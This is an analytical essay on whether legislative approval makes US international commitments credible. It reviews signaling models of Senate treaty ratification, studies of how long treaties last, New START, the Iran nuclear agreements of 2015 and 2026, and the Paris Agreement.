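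Lupu argues that a government can violate rights by passing repressive laws or by ignoring the law. Opposition legislators can vote against such laws, and they can use the attention that ratification attracts to make illegal repression more damaging to the government.

The trade and human rights findings conflict less than they seem to, because veto players protect the status quo. When a country loses a WTO case, the offending tariff or subsidy is often already law, and its beneficiaries need only one veto player to block repeal. An opposition that wants to protect free speech is usually defending existing rights against a new restriction. A divided legislature therefore makes a promise to keep current policy more credible and a promise to change it less credible. Once the legislature passes a statute making the change, that statute becomes the status quo, and the same veto players make it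 harder to repeal.

In an endorsement of Peritz's *Delivering on Promises*, Martin accepts that domestic veto players sometimes lock in policies that violate international commitments. This is awkward for her argument but does not refute *Democratic Commitments*, which treats implementation as the hard part and recommends involving legislators beforehand. However, a legislature that approved the WTO's rules in the 1990s could not have foreseen every dispute that would later require it to act.

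### Do democracies keep their word?

If Martin is right, governments that share power with a legislature should make better partners than those that do not. Gaubatz (1996), in *Democratic states and commitment in international relations*, responded to the older view that changeable public opinion makes democracies unreliable. He found that military alliances between democracies last longer than other alliances. Brett Ashley Leeds, in *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, likewise argued that leaders' ability to commit credibly to future action depends on their domestic institutions.

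Research on leadership turnover supports a similar conclusion. A new leader who depends on different groups in society may have little use for a predecessor's alliance. Democracies are less likely than other states to end alliances after such a change. This may be because the legislature, courts and opposition still limit abrupt changes by a new democratic leader, although elections and open debate could have the same effect.

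Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, object that a lasting alliance does not prove that its members are reliable. States write alliances down to make their intentions more believable. If some states need to do this more than others, how long their alliances last may reflect that need and reveal little about who would fight. An alliance can also last for decades without anyone attacking its members. In trade and monetary policy, researchers have found cases where democracies were worse at complying, sometimes because voters opposed what compliance required.

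In *Domestic institutions and the credibility of international commitment* (1993), Cowhey dealt more specifically with the American system, comparing it with Japan's. He argued that once the United States had made a multilateral commitment, a major reversal required a change in both the president's party and the majority party in Congress. Many of the commitments were in statutes and treaties, and even letting a treaty weaken in practice required Congress to go along.

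Cowhey's account of the late 1940s illustrates Martin's argument well. President Truman needed Republican votes for his plans to rebuild and defend Europe, and in 1948, 30 of the 51 Republican senators reliably supported his policies. The government moved the Marshall Plan, its aid program for Europe, from the State Department to a temporary office under a car executive from Indiana. His task was to run it in a way that Congress would not consider harmful to Midwestern industry. Cowhey thought this made the plan more credible.

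But congressional support also had a price. To please Congress, American negotiators had weakened the International Monetary Fund's power to supervise countries' economic policies.

In Japan, one party had controlled the lower house since 1955, and party leaders often gave officials only the outer limits of a policy. Work on foreign affairs did little for a politician's career. Cowhey argued that other governments also need to be able to observe a country's politics to monitor its promises, and noted that secrecy had long damaged the Soviet Union's credibility on arms control. Open debate in a legislature can help even when legislators do not change the policy, because other governments hear who objects and how strongly, though Kibris's model suggests that legislators have reason to exaggerate.

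### Whether the vote changes anything

A legislature may approve only agreements the country would have kept anyway. Suppose a government negotiates 100 agreements, of which 60 are easy to keep and 40 are hard. It would keep 95% of the easy ones and half of the hard ones, or 77 of the 100. If the legislature approves every easy agreement and rejects every hard one, the government will keep 95% of the approved agreements. A researcher comparing 95% with 77% might conclude that approval makes governments more reliable, although approval has not changed how the government behaves on any agreement.

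Von Stein found an example of this problem in the International Monetary Fund, where states accepted an obligation they would have met easily. Alliances may be another example. Between 1815 and 2003, alliances among democracies were more likely than others to promise consultation rather than automatic military action, and their defense pacts were more likely to limit when members had to fight. Democracies may therefore appear reliable partly because they promise less.

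Martin can reply that screening is useful in itself. A foreign government that cannot itself tell easy agreements from hard ones can trust those that pass the screening and safely offer more in return, much as in her model of joining an institution.

This answer helps a partner decide whether to trust an approved agreement. It is less helpful to a president who wants to make a difficult promise credible, because sending a hard agreement to the legislature does not make it easy. To add credibility, the vote has to change what happens later, by producing a statute, securing money or making it more politically damaging to break the promise. Martin's European findings are the best evidence in her book that legislative participation has an effect beyond screening, since the parliaments could not choose which directives applied to them. Lupu's results also suggest a continuing effect, although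 countries with strong opposition parties may differ in other ways from those without.

### Exit and polarization

Cowhey's rule about reversals holds only if Congress has a say in them. Suppose an opponent of an agreement has a 50% chance of winning the presidency at the next election, and opponents have a 50% chance of winning Congress. If the president and Congress must both agree to withdraw and the two results are independent, the chance of withdrawal is 25%. If the president can withdraw alone, the chance is 50%, and the original vote in Congress has not reduced it. US law is now closer to the second case, at least for withdrawal itself, though repealing a statute still requires another vote in Congress.

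Political polarization weakens the protection even where both branches must agree. If voters increasingly choose the same party for both, the two election results are no longer independent. In the extreme case, the presidency and Congress always change hands together, so requiring both to agree adds no protection and the chance of reversal goes back up to 50%.

Polarization may also turn participation into obstruction. Martin's argument depends on legislators caring enough about a policy to support it in return for changes. If opposition senators gain more from the president's failure than from a better text, early consultation will bring out their objections, but no amendment will satisfy them. This matters especially because treaties need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A president whose party holds 53 seats needs 14 of the other 47 senators. If the share willing to help were as high as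 among Republicans in 1948, about 28 would vote yes and the treaty would pass easily. If only one in ten were willing, it would fall nine votes short.

Leaving hostile legislators out does not solve the problem, because they still control money and legislation. Martin's work on sanctions suggests that conflict between the branches can sometimes make a commitment firmer. The effect depends largely on what Congress wants. A Congress that distrusts a president for being too lenient toward a foreign government can write sanctions into law, which makes them hard to abandon. But the same distrust leads Congress to withhold the money and legislation an arms agreement needs when it dislikes the agreement.

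Polarization could even make a successful vote more informative. If the parties rarely agree, a foreign government that sees both vote for a treaty learns that the promise has unusually broad support. But fewer treaties will win votes from both parties, and support can fade after the vote.

The North Atlantic Treaty, which created NATO, passed the Senate by 82 votes to 13 in 1949. Yet in IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, Nieman and Gibler write that the members most exposed to Russia are also the most skeptical that the alliance would defend them, even after President Biden pledged that it would. Polarization is only one possible reason, since the treaty also lets each member decide what help to give. Still, governments near Russia can learn little from a 1949 vote about what an American president elected in the 2020s would do.

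## Senate ratification as a costly signal, and whether treaties last longer

Presidents can usually avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote by choosing another form of agreement, which binds the United States just as firmly abroad. It is therefore puzzling that they still send some agreements to the Senate, where they risk delay, unwelcome changes to the text and defeat. In *The President’s Rational Choice of a Treaty’s Preratification Pathway*, Setear (2002) proposed that presidents accept these risks to show other countries that the United States is serious. Martin turned this idea into a formal model in *The President and International Commitments* (2003; final version 2005).

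### How a hard vote could reveal a president's intentions

In the model, presidents know whether they mean to comply with an agreement, but the other country does not, and it will offer more to a president it trusts. Suppose this trust brings in benefits worth 1 a year. If the president means to comply, their country might collect the benefits for ten years, so trust is worth 10 to that president. If the president means to cheat, the benefits stop when the other country finds out, perhaps after four years, so trust is worth only 4.

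The president's burden in seeking 67 votes, *c*, consists of the time spent, the favors to senators and the delays to other business. An executive agreement avoids this burden but earns no extra trust.

| Cost of the vote (*c*) | President who means to comply | President who does not | What the other country learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gains 9, so seeks the vote | Gains 3, so seeks the vote | Nothing |
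| 7 | Gains 3, so seeks the vote | Would lose 3, so avoids it | Whether the president means to comply |
| 12 | Would lose 2, so avoids it | Would lose 8, so avoids it | Nothing |

The two presidents choose different vehicles (a separating equilibrium) only when *c* is between 4 and 10. The entry fee in Martin's later model of joining an institution must meet a condition of the same form.

If *c* is close to zero, a dishonest president will seek the vote too. A treaty that no senator opposes is therefore a poor signal, even if it passes by a wide margin.

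The signal also fails when the Senate would reject the agreement no matter who submitted it. Seeking ratification at a cost of 7 would then gain nothing, so even an honest president would sign an executive agreement instead, and the other country could not infer bad faith from the lack of a treaty. The same can happen when the outcome is uncertain. If the effort costs 5 whether or not it succeeds, an honest president will try only if the chance of success is above 50%.

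Whether the cost separates the two presidents also depends on the agreement's value. For an agreement half as valuable, trust would be worth 5 and 2, and a cost of 7 would put off both presidents. For one twice as valuable, trust would be worth 20 and 8, and the same cost would put off neither. Unless senators also demand more for important agreements, the vote may be least informative for those agreements.

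Even when the signal works, it may not be worth having. Nyarko draws on Michael Spence's 1973 work on job applicants, which showed that the ability to signal can leave everyone worse off. Suppose the other country thinks 90% of presidents would comply, and is willing to trust all of them if only one kind of agreement is available. An honest president then gets the full 10. If treaties become available and the other country starts to expect them from honest presidents, an honest president must give up 7 to use one and keeps only 3.

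### Other explanations for the choice

Many political scientists think presidents avoid the Senate when they lack the votes. Under this "evasion hypothesis", a treaty mainly shows that the president expected an easy vote. Lawrence Margolis, whose 1986 book Nyarko summarizes, studied all US agreements from 1943 to 1977 and argued that whether presidents used a treaty depended on how many seats each party held in Congress.

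Hathaway, who examined 3,119 agreements from 1980 to 2000, thinks the choice between a treaty and an executive agreement is largely a matter of historical habit. After the Second World War, Congress wanted lower trade barriers and gave presidents the authority to negotiate them, so executive agreements became normal in trade. Human rights agreements were more controversial, and Congress did not want to make it easier for them to limit American sovereignty. These habits persisted after the reasons for them had gone. If Hathaway is right, a foreign government can learn little from the choice beyond the subject of the agreement.

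Legal caution explains some of the pattern. Nyarko found that 94% of extradition agreements were treaties, the only subject in which treaties outnumbered executive agreements. In 1999 a federal appeals court allowed the government to surrender a suspect to the international tribunal for Rwanda under an executive agreement, but one judge dissented, and scholars still disagree about whether such agreements are enough to authorize a surrender. A president who wants extraditions to survive a court challenge therefore has good reason to use a treaty, regardless of how foreign governments interpret the choice. Curtis Bradley, in *Article II Treaties and Signaling Theory* (2019), argues more generally that domestic law and politics explain the continued use of treaties better than signaling does.

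Yoo (2011), in *Rational Treaties*, agrees that the Senate process sends a signal but thinks it carries different information. His example is a territorial dispute between the United States and China. Each country knows more about its own military strength than the other does, and each has reason to exaggerate it. If the president agrees to divide the territory, senators will ask at public hearings why the United States didn't get more. To defend the deal, officials testifying under oath have to reveal how they rate the country's chances in a war. China can use this information to judge whether the deal is fair before deciding whether to ratify it.

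Yoo accuses Setear and Martin of confusing the problem of revealing information before an agreement with the problem of whether a country will keep its promise later. He thinks treaties are better at revealing information, while statutes give a stronger guarantee afterwards because they are harder to terminate. His claim about statutes depends on who has the power to withdraw.

Yoo also saw that the hearings might mislead. China could suspect the president and the Senate of staging a fight to make approval look difficult. But if two thirds of the senators readily approve, China may conclude that it gave up too much, like a car buyer whose first offer the dealer accepts at once.

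A treaty may also be only slightly harder to approve than a new statute. Yoo calculates that the 34 senators needed to block a treaty could represent as little as 7.4% of the population. The president may therefore need support from states with about 93% of the population, against 84% for a bill that needs a simple majority. But most bills face a filibuster, which 41 senators can sustain, and by Yoo's figures those senators could represent only about 10% of the population. That reduces the difference to under three percentage points, and a bill must also pass the House. A treaty is much more clearly the harder route when Congress has authorized the agreement in advance, because the alternative then requires no new vote.

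### Do presidents save treaties for valuable agreements?

Martin looked for cases where the theories make different predictions. If presidents use treaties as signals, they should use them for high-benefit agreements, where the other country's trust is worth the effort. If presidents are mainly avoiding a hostile Senate, treaties should become more common when the Senate is friendly.

Martin tested this on 4,953 agreements that the United States made between 1980 and 1999. Nobody can observe an agreement's value directly, so she used three stand-ins: whether the agreement had more than two parties, the size of the partner's economy and the partner's income per person.

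Martin measured support in the Senate by multiplying the number of seats held by the president's party by how consistently its members voted together, then subtracting the same figure for the opposition. If the president's party has 55 seats and votes together 80% of the time, and the opposition has 45 seats and votes together 90% of the time, the score is 44 − 40.5, or 3.5. She found that the value of the agreement predicted the use of treaties, but this score did not.

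This is stronger evidence against the evasion hypothesis than for signaling. Two of the three proxies describe the partner rather than the agreement, so a minor technical deal with Japan scores as highly on them as a major one. Treaties might also be common among valuable agreements because senators insist on voting on anything important. In that case, a treaty would show what the Senate cares about but little about the president's intentions.

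Nyarko found that only 1% of defense agreements were treaties, which is surprising if presidents use treaties for the most important subjects. This also seems to count against Yoo, who expected treaties to be most useful in security matters, where governments keep the most secrets. Hathaway's account fits little better, since treaties made up only 17% of human rights agreements, compared with 5% across all subjects, and trade was close to that average.

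However, these percentages give a routine arrangement the same weight as a historic pact. Swaine points out in *Samsons or Methuselahs?* that presidents might conclude most human rights agreements in other ways and still face demands to submit the prominent ones as treaties. The same could be true of defense agreements.

Researchers disagree about how many agreements there are. Nyarko's main source lists 6,148 for 1980 to 2000, almost twice as many as Hathaway found by combining several collections. This difference may explain some of the disagreement about what drives the choice between treaties and executive agreements.

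### Do treaties last longer?

Nyarko thought that presidents' choices were indirect evidence of whether treaties are more reliable. Many motives can produce the same pattern of choices, so he looked at what happened to the agreements afterwards.

Each year the State Department publishes *Treaties in Force*, a list of current US agreements. Nyarko followed 7,966 agreements signed between 1982 and 2012 and counted each one as ended when it disappeared from the list. About 5% of the agreements, roughly 400, were treaties. By the end of the period, about 20% of all the agreements had ended, after an average of 7.3 years.

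He analyzed them with a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. It estimates the risk that an agreement of a given age will end in a given year:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × *e*^(*βT* + controls)

Here *h*₀(*t*) is the baseline risk at age *t*, and *T* is 1 for a treaty and 0 for an executive agreement. If *β* is zero, the choice between a treaty and an executive agreement doesn't affect the risk. If *β* is −1.2, a treaty's risk each year is about 30% (*e*^−1.2) of the risk for an otherwise similar executive agreement.

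The analysis controlled for the president who signed the agreement, its subject (in 38 categories) and the partner country. Some versions also included the share of Senate seats held by the president's party and whether different parties controlled the White House and Congress, and another used Martin's measure of Senate support. Treaties lasted significantly longer in every version.

In his working paper, Nyarko illustrated the size of the difference with a defense agreement between the United States and Mexico signed under President Reagan. The estimated chance that it would end during the period was 14% if it was a treaty and 40% if it was an executive agreement. The paper also gives these probabilities as 0.15 and 0.5, but those figures appear to be cumulative hazards, which are risks summed over the years. Converted to probabilities, they are 14% and 39%, close to the first pair. The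 comparison is rather hypothetical because so few defense agreements are treaties.

The State Department's list does not separate sole executive agreements from those that Congress authorized. Earlier studies had put the sole agreements at 5% or 6% of the total. To check whether they explained the result, Nyarko removed up to a tenth of the agreements, starting with the shortest-lived, as if these were all sole executive agreements. Treaties still lasted longer. But Congress had probably authorized most of the remaining executive agreements in advance, so the result is much weaker evidence about the rare agreements that Congress approves after negotiation.

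Nyarko also tried to test Martin's explanation directly. If treaties last longer because only committed presidents will go to the trouble of getting Senate consent, the difference should be greatest when the Senate is least friendly. A treaty's estimated yearly risk of ending was about 27% of an executive agreement's when the president had weak support (*β* = −1.315) and 31% when support was stronger (*β* = −1.171). The gap is in the predicted direction but small. Nyarko called the evidence preliminary, because the president's party usually held between 45 and 55 seats and so always needed opposition votes for a treaty.

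Presidents may also choose treaties for agreements they already expect to last. Controlling for subject hardly changed the estimate, so this selection would have to be stronger within subjects than between them. That is possible, because a tax treaty and a minor tax arrangement with the same country could easily differ more in importance than the average tax agreement and the average fisheries agreement.

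### Agreements with an end date

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos objected that Nyarko had left out the most important variable, how long the parties wanted the agreement to last. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), she found that more than half of a random sample of 234 agreements from around the world had a limited term. Among the 76 that included the United States, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a limited term.

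This could produce Nyarko's result even if no country ever broke a promise. Suppose the United States makes 100 executive agreements, 40 with five-year terms and 60 with no end date, and 100 treaties, 14 of them with five-year terms. It keeps them all. Thirty years later, 40% of the executive agreements and 14% of the treaties have disappeared from the list, as in Nyarko's example.

Nyarko's method can treat an agreement as short-lived when the governments replaced it with a new one and kept cooperating. Koremenos illustrates this problem with four agreements for sending surplus American crops to Taiwan, which the two governments concluded within about a decade in the 1950s and 1960s, changing the terms each time. These four predate Nyarko's data, but his method would treat each one as short-lived, and his data include later executive agreements that sent surplus crops to developing countries.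 His subject controls should remove some of this problem, but not where agreements on the same subject have different terms.

Koremenos argues that an end date can make a promise more credible. The 1962 International Coffee Agreement set export quotas to support the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted quotas that would preserve their dominance, while African producers expected to grow and wanted flexibility. A limited term let both sides accept the 1962 quotas because they knew they could renegotiate. Brazil's share eventually fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. The United States joined because it feared that falling coffee prices would destabilize Latin America during the Cold War, but it would probably have refused an indefinite commitment.

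The coffee agreement shows that a serious promise can be short-term. Koremenos contrasts it with the convention against racial discrimination, which has no end date but, in her view, required much less change from the United States. The coffee agreement was itself a treaty in the American sense, however, so it does not show that executive agreements are just as reliable.

A short term might still be a sign of weak commitment, because a president who doubts the country's willingness to comply may insist on one. Nyarko used this argument to defend counting expired agreements as failures. Swaine accepts that the argument may hold for some agreements, but notes that nobody knows how many, or which party's reliability was in doubt.

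Swaine objects more broadly to using the list because an agreement can disappear from it when either country withdraws, when both agree to end it or when they replace it with something better. Only American withdrawal is clear evidence about American reliability. Nyarko's method counts START I, the US–Soviet nuclear arms treaty of 1991, as a failure because it dropped off the list after its term expired in 2009.

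Agreements can also stay on the list after they have stopped working, so a country that breaks an agreement without leaving it looks perfectly reliable in data like these. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the treaty that replaced START I, in February 2023, but the treaty remained formally in force until it expired in February 2026.

The difficulty of ratification could explain why treaties last. Officials can replace an executive agreement authorized by an existing statute without returning to Congress, so they may update it whenever circumstances change. Replacing a treaty usually requires another two-thirds vote in the Senate, so governments may leave an outdated one in place. Nyarko's result would then reflect how hard treaties are to revise, whether or not the presidents who signed them were more committed.

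Nyarko established a large difference in how long treaties and executive agreements last, which earlier theories had not measured. But a government deciding whether to trust the United States would learn more from how often the country kept each kind of agreement once it had become burdensome. Measuring that would require judging compliance across subjects as different as taxes and missiles, the problem Nyarko was trying to avoid.

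### Who wanted a treaty?

If a Senate vote makes American promises more believable, foreign governments should sometimes ask for one. Martin wrote that allies occasionally demand that the United States turn an executive agreement into a treaty, and Nyarko cited three cases in which he thought other countries had insisted on the treaty form. Swaine reexamined all three cases and disagreed with Nyarko's reading of them.

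The earliest is SALT II, a 1979 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit long-range nuclear weapons. The limits on offensive weapons in its predecessor, SALT I, had been set by a congressional-executive agreement. According to Swaine, the Senate forced the change to a treaty. Soviet officials complained instead that the Americans wanted to put some of the commitments into a separate short-term protocol, and demanded that these go into the main treaty.

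In 2002 the United States and Russia negotiated the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT, or the Moscow Treaty). The Bush administration first proposed that each country announce its own nonbinding cuts, but Russia insisted on a binding agreement and the administration gave way. An executive agreement would also have been binding, however, and Swaine finds that the demand for a treaty came from American senators.

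The Philippines comes closest to supporting the signaling theory. When it negotiated with the United States over American military bases on its territory, the Philippine government wanted the US Senate to vote on the agreement because, it said, Philippine law required both countries' senates to approve it. The United States resisted submitting the agreement to its Senate, and the Philippine Senate then rejected it.

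Nyarko's working paper is closer to Swaine's account than this disagreement suggests. It cites earlier research indicating that the government had planned both SALT II and the agreement with Russia as executive agreements and changed them to treaties under pressure from the Senate. Swaine's reading of the cases seems better. Russia's behavior in 2002 is evidence that governments care whether a promise is binding, but not that they care which legislators approve it.

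A foreign government can still learn something when the Senate insists on a treaty, because the president could abandon the agreement instead of fighting for it. In the earlier example, a president who does not mean to comply avoids a vote because he loses 7 by seeking it and being trusted is worth only 4 to him. But once executive agreements are no longer an option, avoiding the vote means having no agreement. If signing the agreement also brings him good publicity worth 4, his total gain is 8, and he will seek the vote even though he does not mean to comply. The signal is therefore weaker when the president cannot choose between a treaty and an executive agreement.

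Swaine suspects that senators sometimes demand a treaty because they hope to defeat it. The theory also requires other countries to know, before they commit themselves, whether the president will use a treaty or another form of agreement, and Swaine doubts that they usually do. Such advance knowledge is especially unlikely when many countries are negotiating at once. In a two-country negotiation, the other government can more easily ask, or delay its own ratification until the Senate has voted.

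### What New START cost

In April 2010, President Obama signed New START, an agreement with Russia to cut the two countries' long-range nuclear arsenals by 30%. Yoo notes that by that summer Obama could count on 59 votes from his own side. He needed at least eight more if every senator voted.

*The Ratification Premium*, by Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, describes how Obama agreed to a major modernization of American nuclear weapons to win over influential senators on New START. Ratifying a treaty that reduced the number of weapons therefore meant spending more on the ones that remained.

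Kreps and her colleagues compared New START with three other agreements. Two Republican presidents, Nixon and George W. Bush, easily won approval for SALT I and the Moscow Treaty. President Carter had to offer senators much more for SALT II. He nearly reached a deal to raise defense spending in return for their approval, but a series of crises made the Soviet Union look more dangerous, and the concessions needed for approval became too great.

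Their explanation is that senators have trouble judging whether an arms agreement is safe and wonder whether a president who favors smaller forces would tell them if it wasn't. In their model, a politician's satisfaction depends on the resources left over for other uses and on the country's share of military power:

*U* = (1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*/(*m* + *f*)

The United States spends a share *m* of its resources on the military, and its adversary spends *f*. Hawks, who care more about military power than doves do, have a higher *g*.

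Suppose both countries spend 25% and sign a treaty to cut this to 15%. Let *g* be 0.64 for a dove and 1.44 for a hawk.

| | No treaty | Both countries cut | Only the United States cuts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dove | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.09 |
| Hawk | 1.47 | 1.57 | 1.39 |

A hawkish president will sign a treaty only if the adversary is likely to comply. A dovish president, who wanted to cut spending anyway, does better with the treaty even if the adversary cheats. Senators can therefore infer that a treaty is safe when a hawkish president recommends it, but they learn nothing from a dovish president's recommendation.

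Kreps and colleagues argue that doves can solve this problem by getting a hawkish defense specialist in the Senate to endorse the treaty, if necessary in return for a favor. Other senators can trust the endorsement even if they know about the favor, provided it is too small to win support for an unsafe treaty. Suppose the hawk in the table belongs to the opposition and values denying the president a victory at 0.15. A safe treaty is worth 0.10 to this senator and an unsafe one −0.08, so the senator would endorse a safe treaty for a favor worth slightly more than 0.05, but an unsafe one only for a favor worth more than 0.23. If the president offers a favor worth 0.10, the senator will endorse the treaty only if it is safe.

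The evidence covers only four agreements, and the hawks in these cases were also Republicans. Democratic senators have generally been more supportive of arms control, so a Republican president can expect votes from both parties. A Democratic president faces opponents who may dislike the treaty, the president or both. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that hawkishness and partisanship may be impossible to tell apart in practice.

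Their findings also cast doubt on the idea that a president shows his commitment by giving up a lot to win a Senate vote. Obama and Carter gave up more in seeking ratification than Nixon and Bush, but this doesn't mean they were more likely to keep their promises. How much a president had to give up depended heavily on how much senators trusted him on defense. A foreign government that treated an easy ratification as a bad sign might therefore distrust a hawk whose treaty was politically secure.

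In Martin's model, winning the Senate vote burdens only the president, but it may also burden the other country. Nuclear modernization cost American taxpayers money and left Russia facing newer weapons. Agreeing to it showed that Obama wanted the treaty badly enough to make a large concession at home, but the United States would not recover the money by staying in the treaty or lose the weapons by leaving it.

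Voters were unlikely to punish withdrawal, either. In a Pew survey taken shortly before the Senate approved New START in December 2010, 83% of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about the treaty.

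## Executive agreements and nonbinding pledges made without a vote in Congress

Five years after signing New START, Obama concluded a nuclear deal with Iran that most senators opposed. He didn't need their consent, because the deal was not legally binding and existing statutes let him ease sanctions. Presidents make most of their international promises without a vote in Congress on the text. Some of these promises have stayed in force after the presidents who made them left office, while others ended soon after a successor took over.

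### What a president can promise alone

Without Congress, presidents can safely promise only what they have the power to do themselves. They can recognize a foreign government or move troops, but they cannot repeal a statute or spend money that Congress has not appropriated. These limits are hard to enforce. Hathaway (2009) argued in *Presidential Power over International Law* that a 2008 security agreement with Iraq clearly exceeded President George W. Bush's authority, but the agreement took effect anyway.

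Statutes often add to these powers, for example by letting the president waive a sanction. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president freeze or release foreign assets during a declared emergency. President Carter relied on it on January 19, 1981, his last full day in office, in a deal to free 52 American hostages in Iran. In return, the United States agreed to release frozen Iranian assets and move American companies' claims against Iran from US courts to an international tribunal.

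The hostages left Iran the day after the agreement was made, just after Ronald Reagan became president. The United States had what it wanted but still had to carry out much of its side of the bargain. Reagan did so, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement that summer, partly because of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Congress had never voted on the agreement, so a promise can survive a change of party in the White House without a congressional vote. But Reagan had a reason to keep this one, since it set aside some of Iran's money to pay American claimants.

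Reagan inherited a legal obligation because a binding agreement binds the state, not just the president who made it. A new president must comply with it, withdraw lawfully or put the country in breach. A nonbinding pledge creates no such duty. Hollis (2026), in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, notes that a government can usually end such a pledge immediately and faces no legal sanctions for breaking it. The new president still has to consider how other governments will react.

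### The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran

In July 2015, Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. For 15 years, Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% typical of nuclear weapons, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. International inspectors would check that Iran complied. In return, the other governments would lift sanctions. President Obama lifted American sanctions largely with waivers, which left the sanctions laws in place. The United States promised to seek their repeal after eight years, long after Obama would have left office.

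The State Department told Congress that the 2015 Iran nuclear deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, and that nobody had signed it. When a congressman asked why it wasn't a treaty, Secretary of State John Kerry replied that it had become "physically impossible" to get one through the Senate.

On March 9, 2015, during the talks, 47 Republican senators gave Iran's leaders a similar warning in an open letter. They wrote that a deal without congressional approval would be a mere executive agreement, which the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen." Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, answered that revoking it would violate international law. The final deal gave Iran even less legal protection than the executive agreement the senators described. In Kibris's model, legislators have reason to exaggerate their opposition, but this warning proved accurate.

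Two months later, Congress passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act. It required the president to submit any agreement related to Iran's nuclear program, binding or not, and barred him from easing statutory sanctions while Congress reviewed it. The Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026) explains that Congress could approve the agreement, disapprove it or do nothing. Sanctions relief could go ahead unless a resolution of disapproval became law. Such a resolution would not invalidate the agreement itself.

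This procedure gave the deal's supporters the advantage that a treaty's opponents usually have. Under the review act, the president could veto a resolution of disapproval, and 34 senators, the same number that can block a treaty, could then save the deal by sustaining the veto. Obama never had to use his veto. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to end debate on the resolution of disapproval, two short of the 60 needed, and the House rejected a resolution approving the deal by 269 votes to 162. The deal went ahead with the backing of 42 senators, 25 fewer than the 67 needed for a treaty.

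President Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal on May 8, 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within its limits. One of his objections, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *What Do ‘Expert Level’ Talks Signal*, was that the deal did not restrict Iran's missile program. He did not need a vote or a notice period to withdraw, and because Congress had never repealed the sanctions, he could restore them by ending the waivers. Iran stayed within the main limits for another year and then exceeded them in stages. By April 2021, it was enriching uranium to 60%.

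When President Biden tried to revive the deal, Iran demanded a guarantee that no later president would abandon it again. The administration said it could not give one, because a political commitment could not bind Biden's successors. The talks stalled in 2022. Iran's demand was only one obstacle, since the two sides also disagreed over American sanctions on Iran's Revolutionary Guards and an investigation into traces of uranium at undeclared sites.

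The nonbinding form made withdrawal easier but probably did not cause it. Republican opposition kept Obama from getting a treaty, and it was also a large part of why the next Republican president withdrew. A deal that could win 67 Senate votes would have had many Republican supporters and might have lasted longer in any form. The realistic alternative in 2015 was no deal. Iran received sanctions relief for a little over two years and limited its nuclear program for somewhat longer, so even this weak promise gave each side something.

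### The 2026 memorandum

In Trump's second term, attacks on Iran twice interrupted talks on a new nuclear agreement, first in June 2025 and then in February 2026, when the United States and Israel started a war. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) describes the 14-paragraph memorandum that Trump and Iran's president signed on June 17, after an April ceasefire. They promised to end the war and negotiate a final nuclear agreement within 60 days, though the talks could be extended. The United States would allow Iranian oil sales immediately and eventually end all sanctions. Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons.

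Lawyers have disagreed about whether the Islamabad memorandum between the United States and Iran is binding. In FDD's *Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), Orde Kittrie, a former State Department lawyer, calls the text ambiguous. It contains words such as "undertake" and "agree", which usually indicate a legal obligation, but has no rules for amending it, ending it or settling disputes. The two governments could have removed the doubt by adding a sentence stating whether the memorandum was binding.

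The review act has no expiration date and covers nonbinding agreements, so Kittrie thinks it clearly applied. The White House sent Congress the text on June 18 but did not send the required report on verification or the president's certification. On June 22, before the 30-day review period had ended, the Treasury Department licensed Iranian oil sales.

Semafor reported that Vice President Vance was "quite confident" that the administration could lift the sanctions temporarily without Congress, citing a Justice Department memo that the administration had not published by the end of June. The administration could argue that the act applies only to the 2015 deal. Executive Functions' *The President is Legally Barred from Waiving Iranian Sanctions* rejects this argument because the act's central provisions refer to agreements with Iran in general terms. The Congressional Research Service suggested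 another argument, that a promise merely to negotiate about the nuclear program might not count as an agreement related to it. Semafor also cited Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, who thought that the administration probably lacked the authority but that a lawsuit would likely fail because few people would have the right to bring one.

The memorandum called for immediate sanctions relief, but an article in Just Security calculated that the review act prohibited relief for about 35 days. If President Trump had obeyed the act, he would have broken his promise to Iran within a day of making it. His promise to end all sanctions was even harder to keep, because a president can waive some sanctions but cannot repeal the statutes that impose them. Republican Senator James Lankford, quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *The law that could help Congress kill Trump's Iran deal*, thought a deal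 would last only if Congress voted on it.

The memorandum failed before any of this mattered. Fighting resumed within two weeks, after the United States accused Iran of drone attacks on ships. According to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026), the negotiators had made too little progress by the time the 60 days ran out in August. In December, Iran's foreign minister still called the memorandum an "available basis" for talks, while a naval commander said the Strait of Hormuz remained closed. A vote in Congress would not have settled who was attacking ships, though it might have settled the sanctions question.

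### The Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement on climate change is binding, but it does not legally require countries to meet their emissions targets, which are its most important promises. Each country must only submit a target and report on its progress. In the last hours of the 2015 negotiations, the Americans insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in a clause about rich countries' targets. A binding target might have required the Senate's consent. Nixon (2026), in *Congress Can’t Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn’t Know About*, lists Obama's emissions pledge among the commitments that were probably nonbinding.

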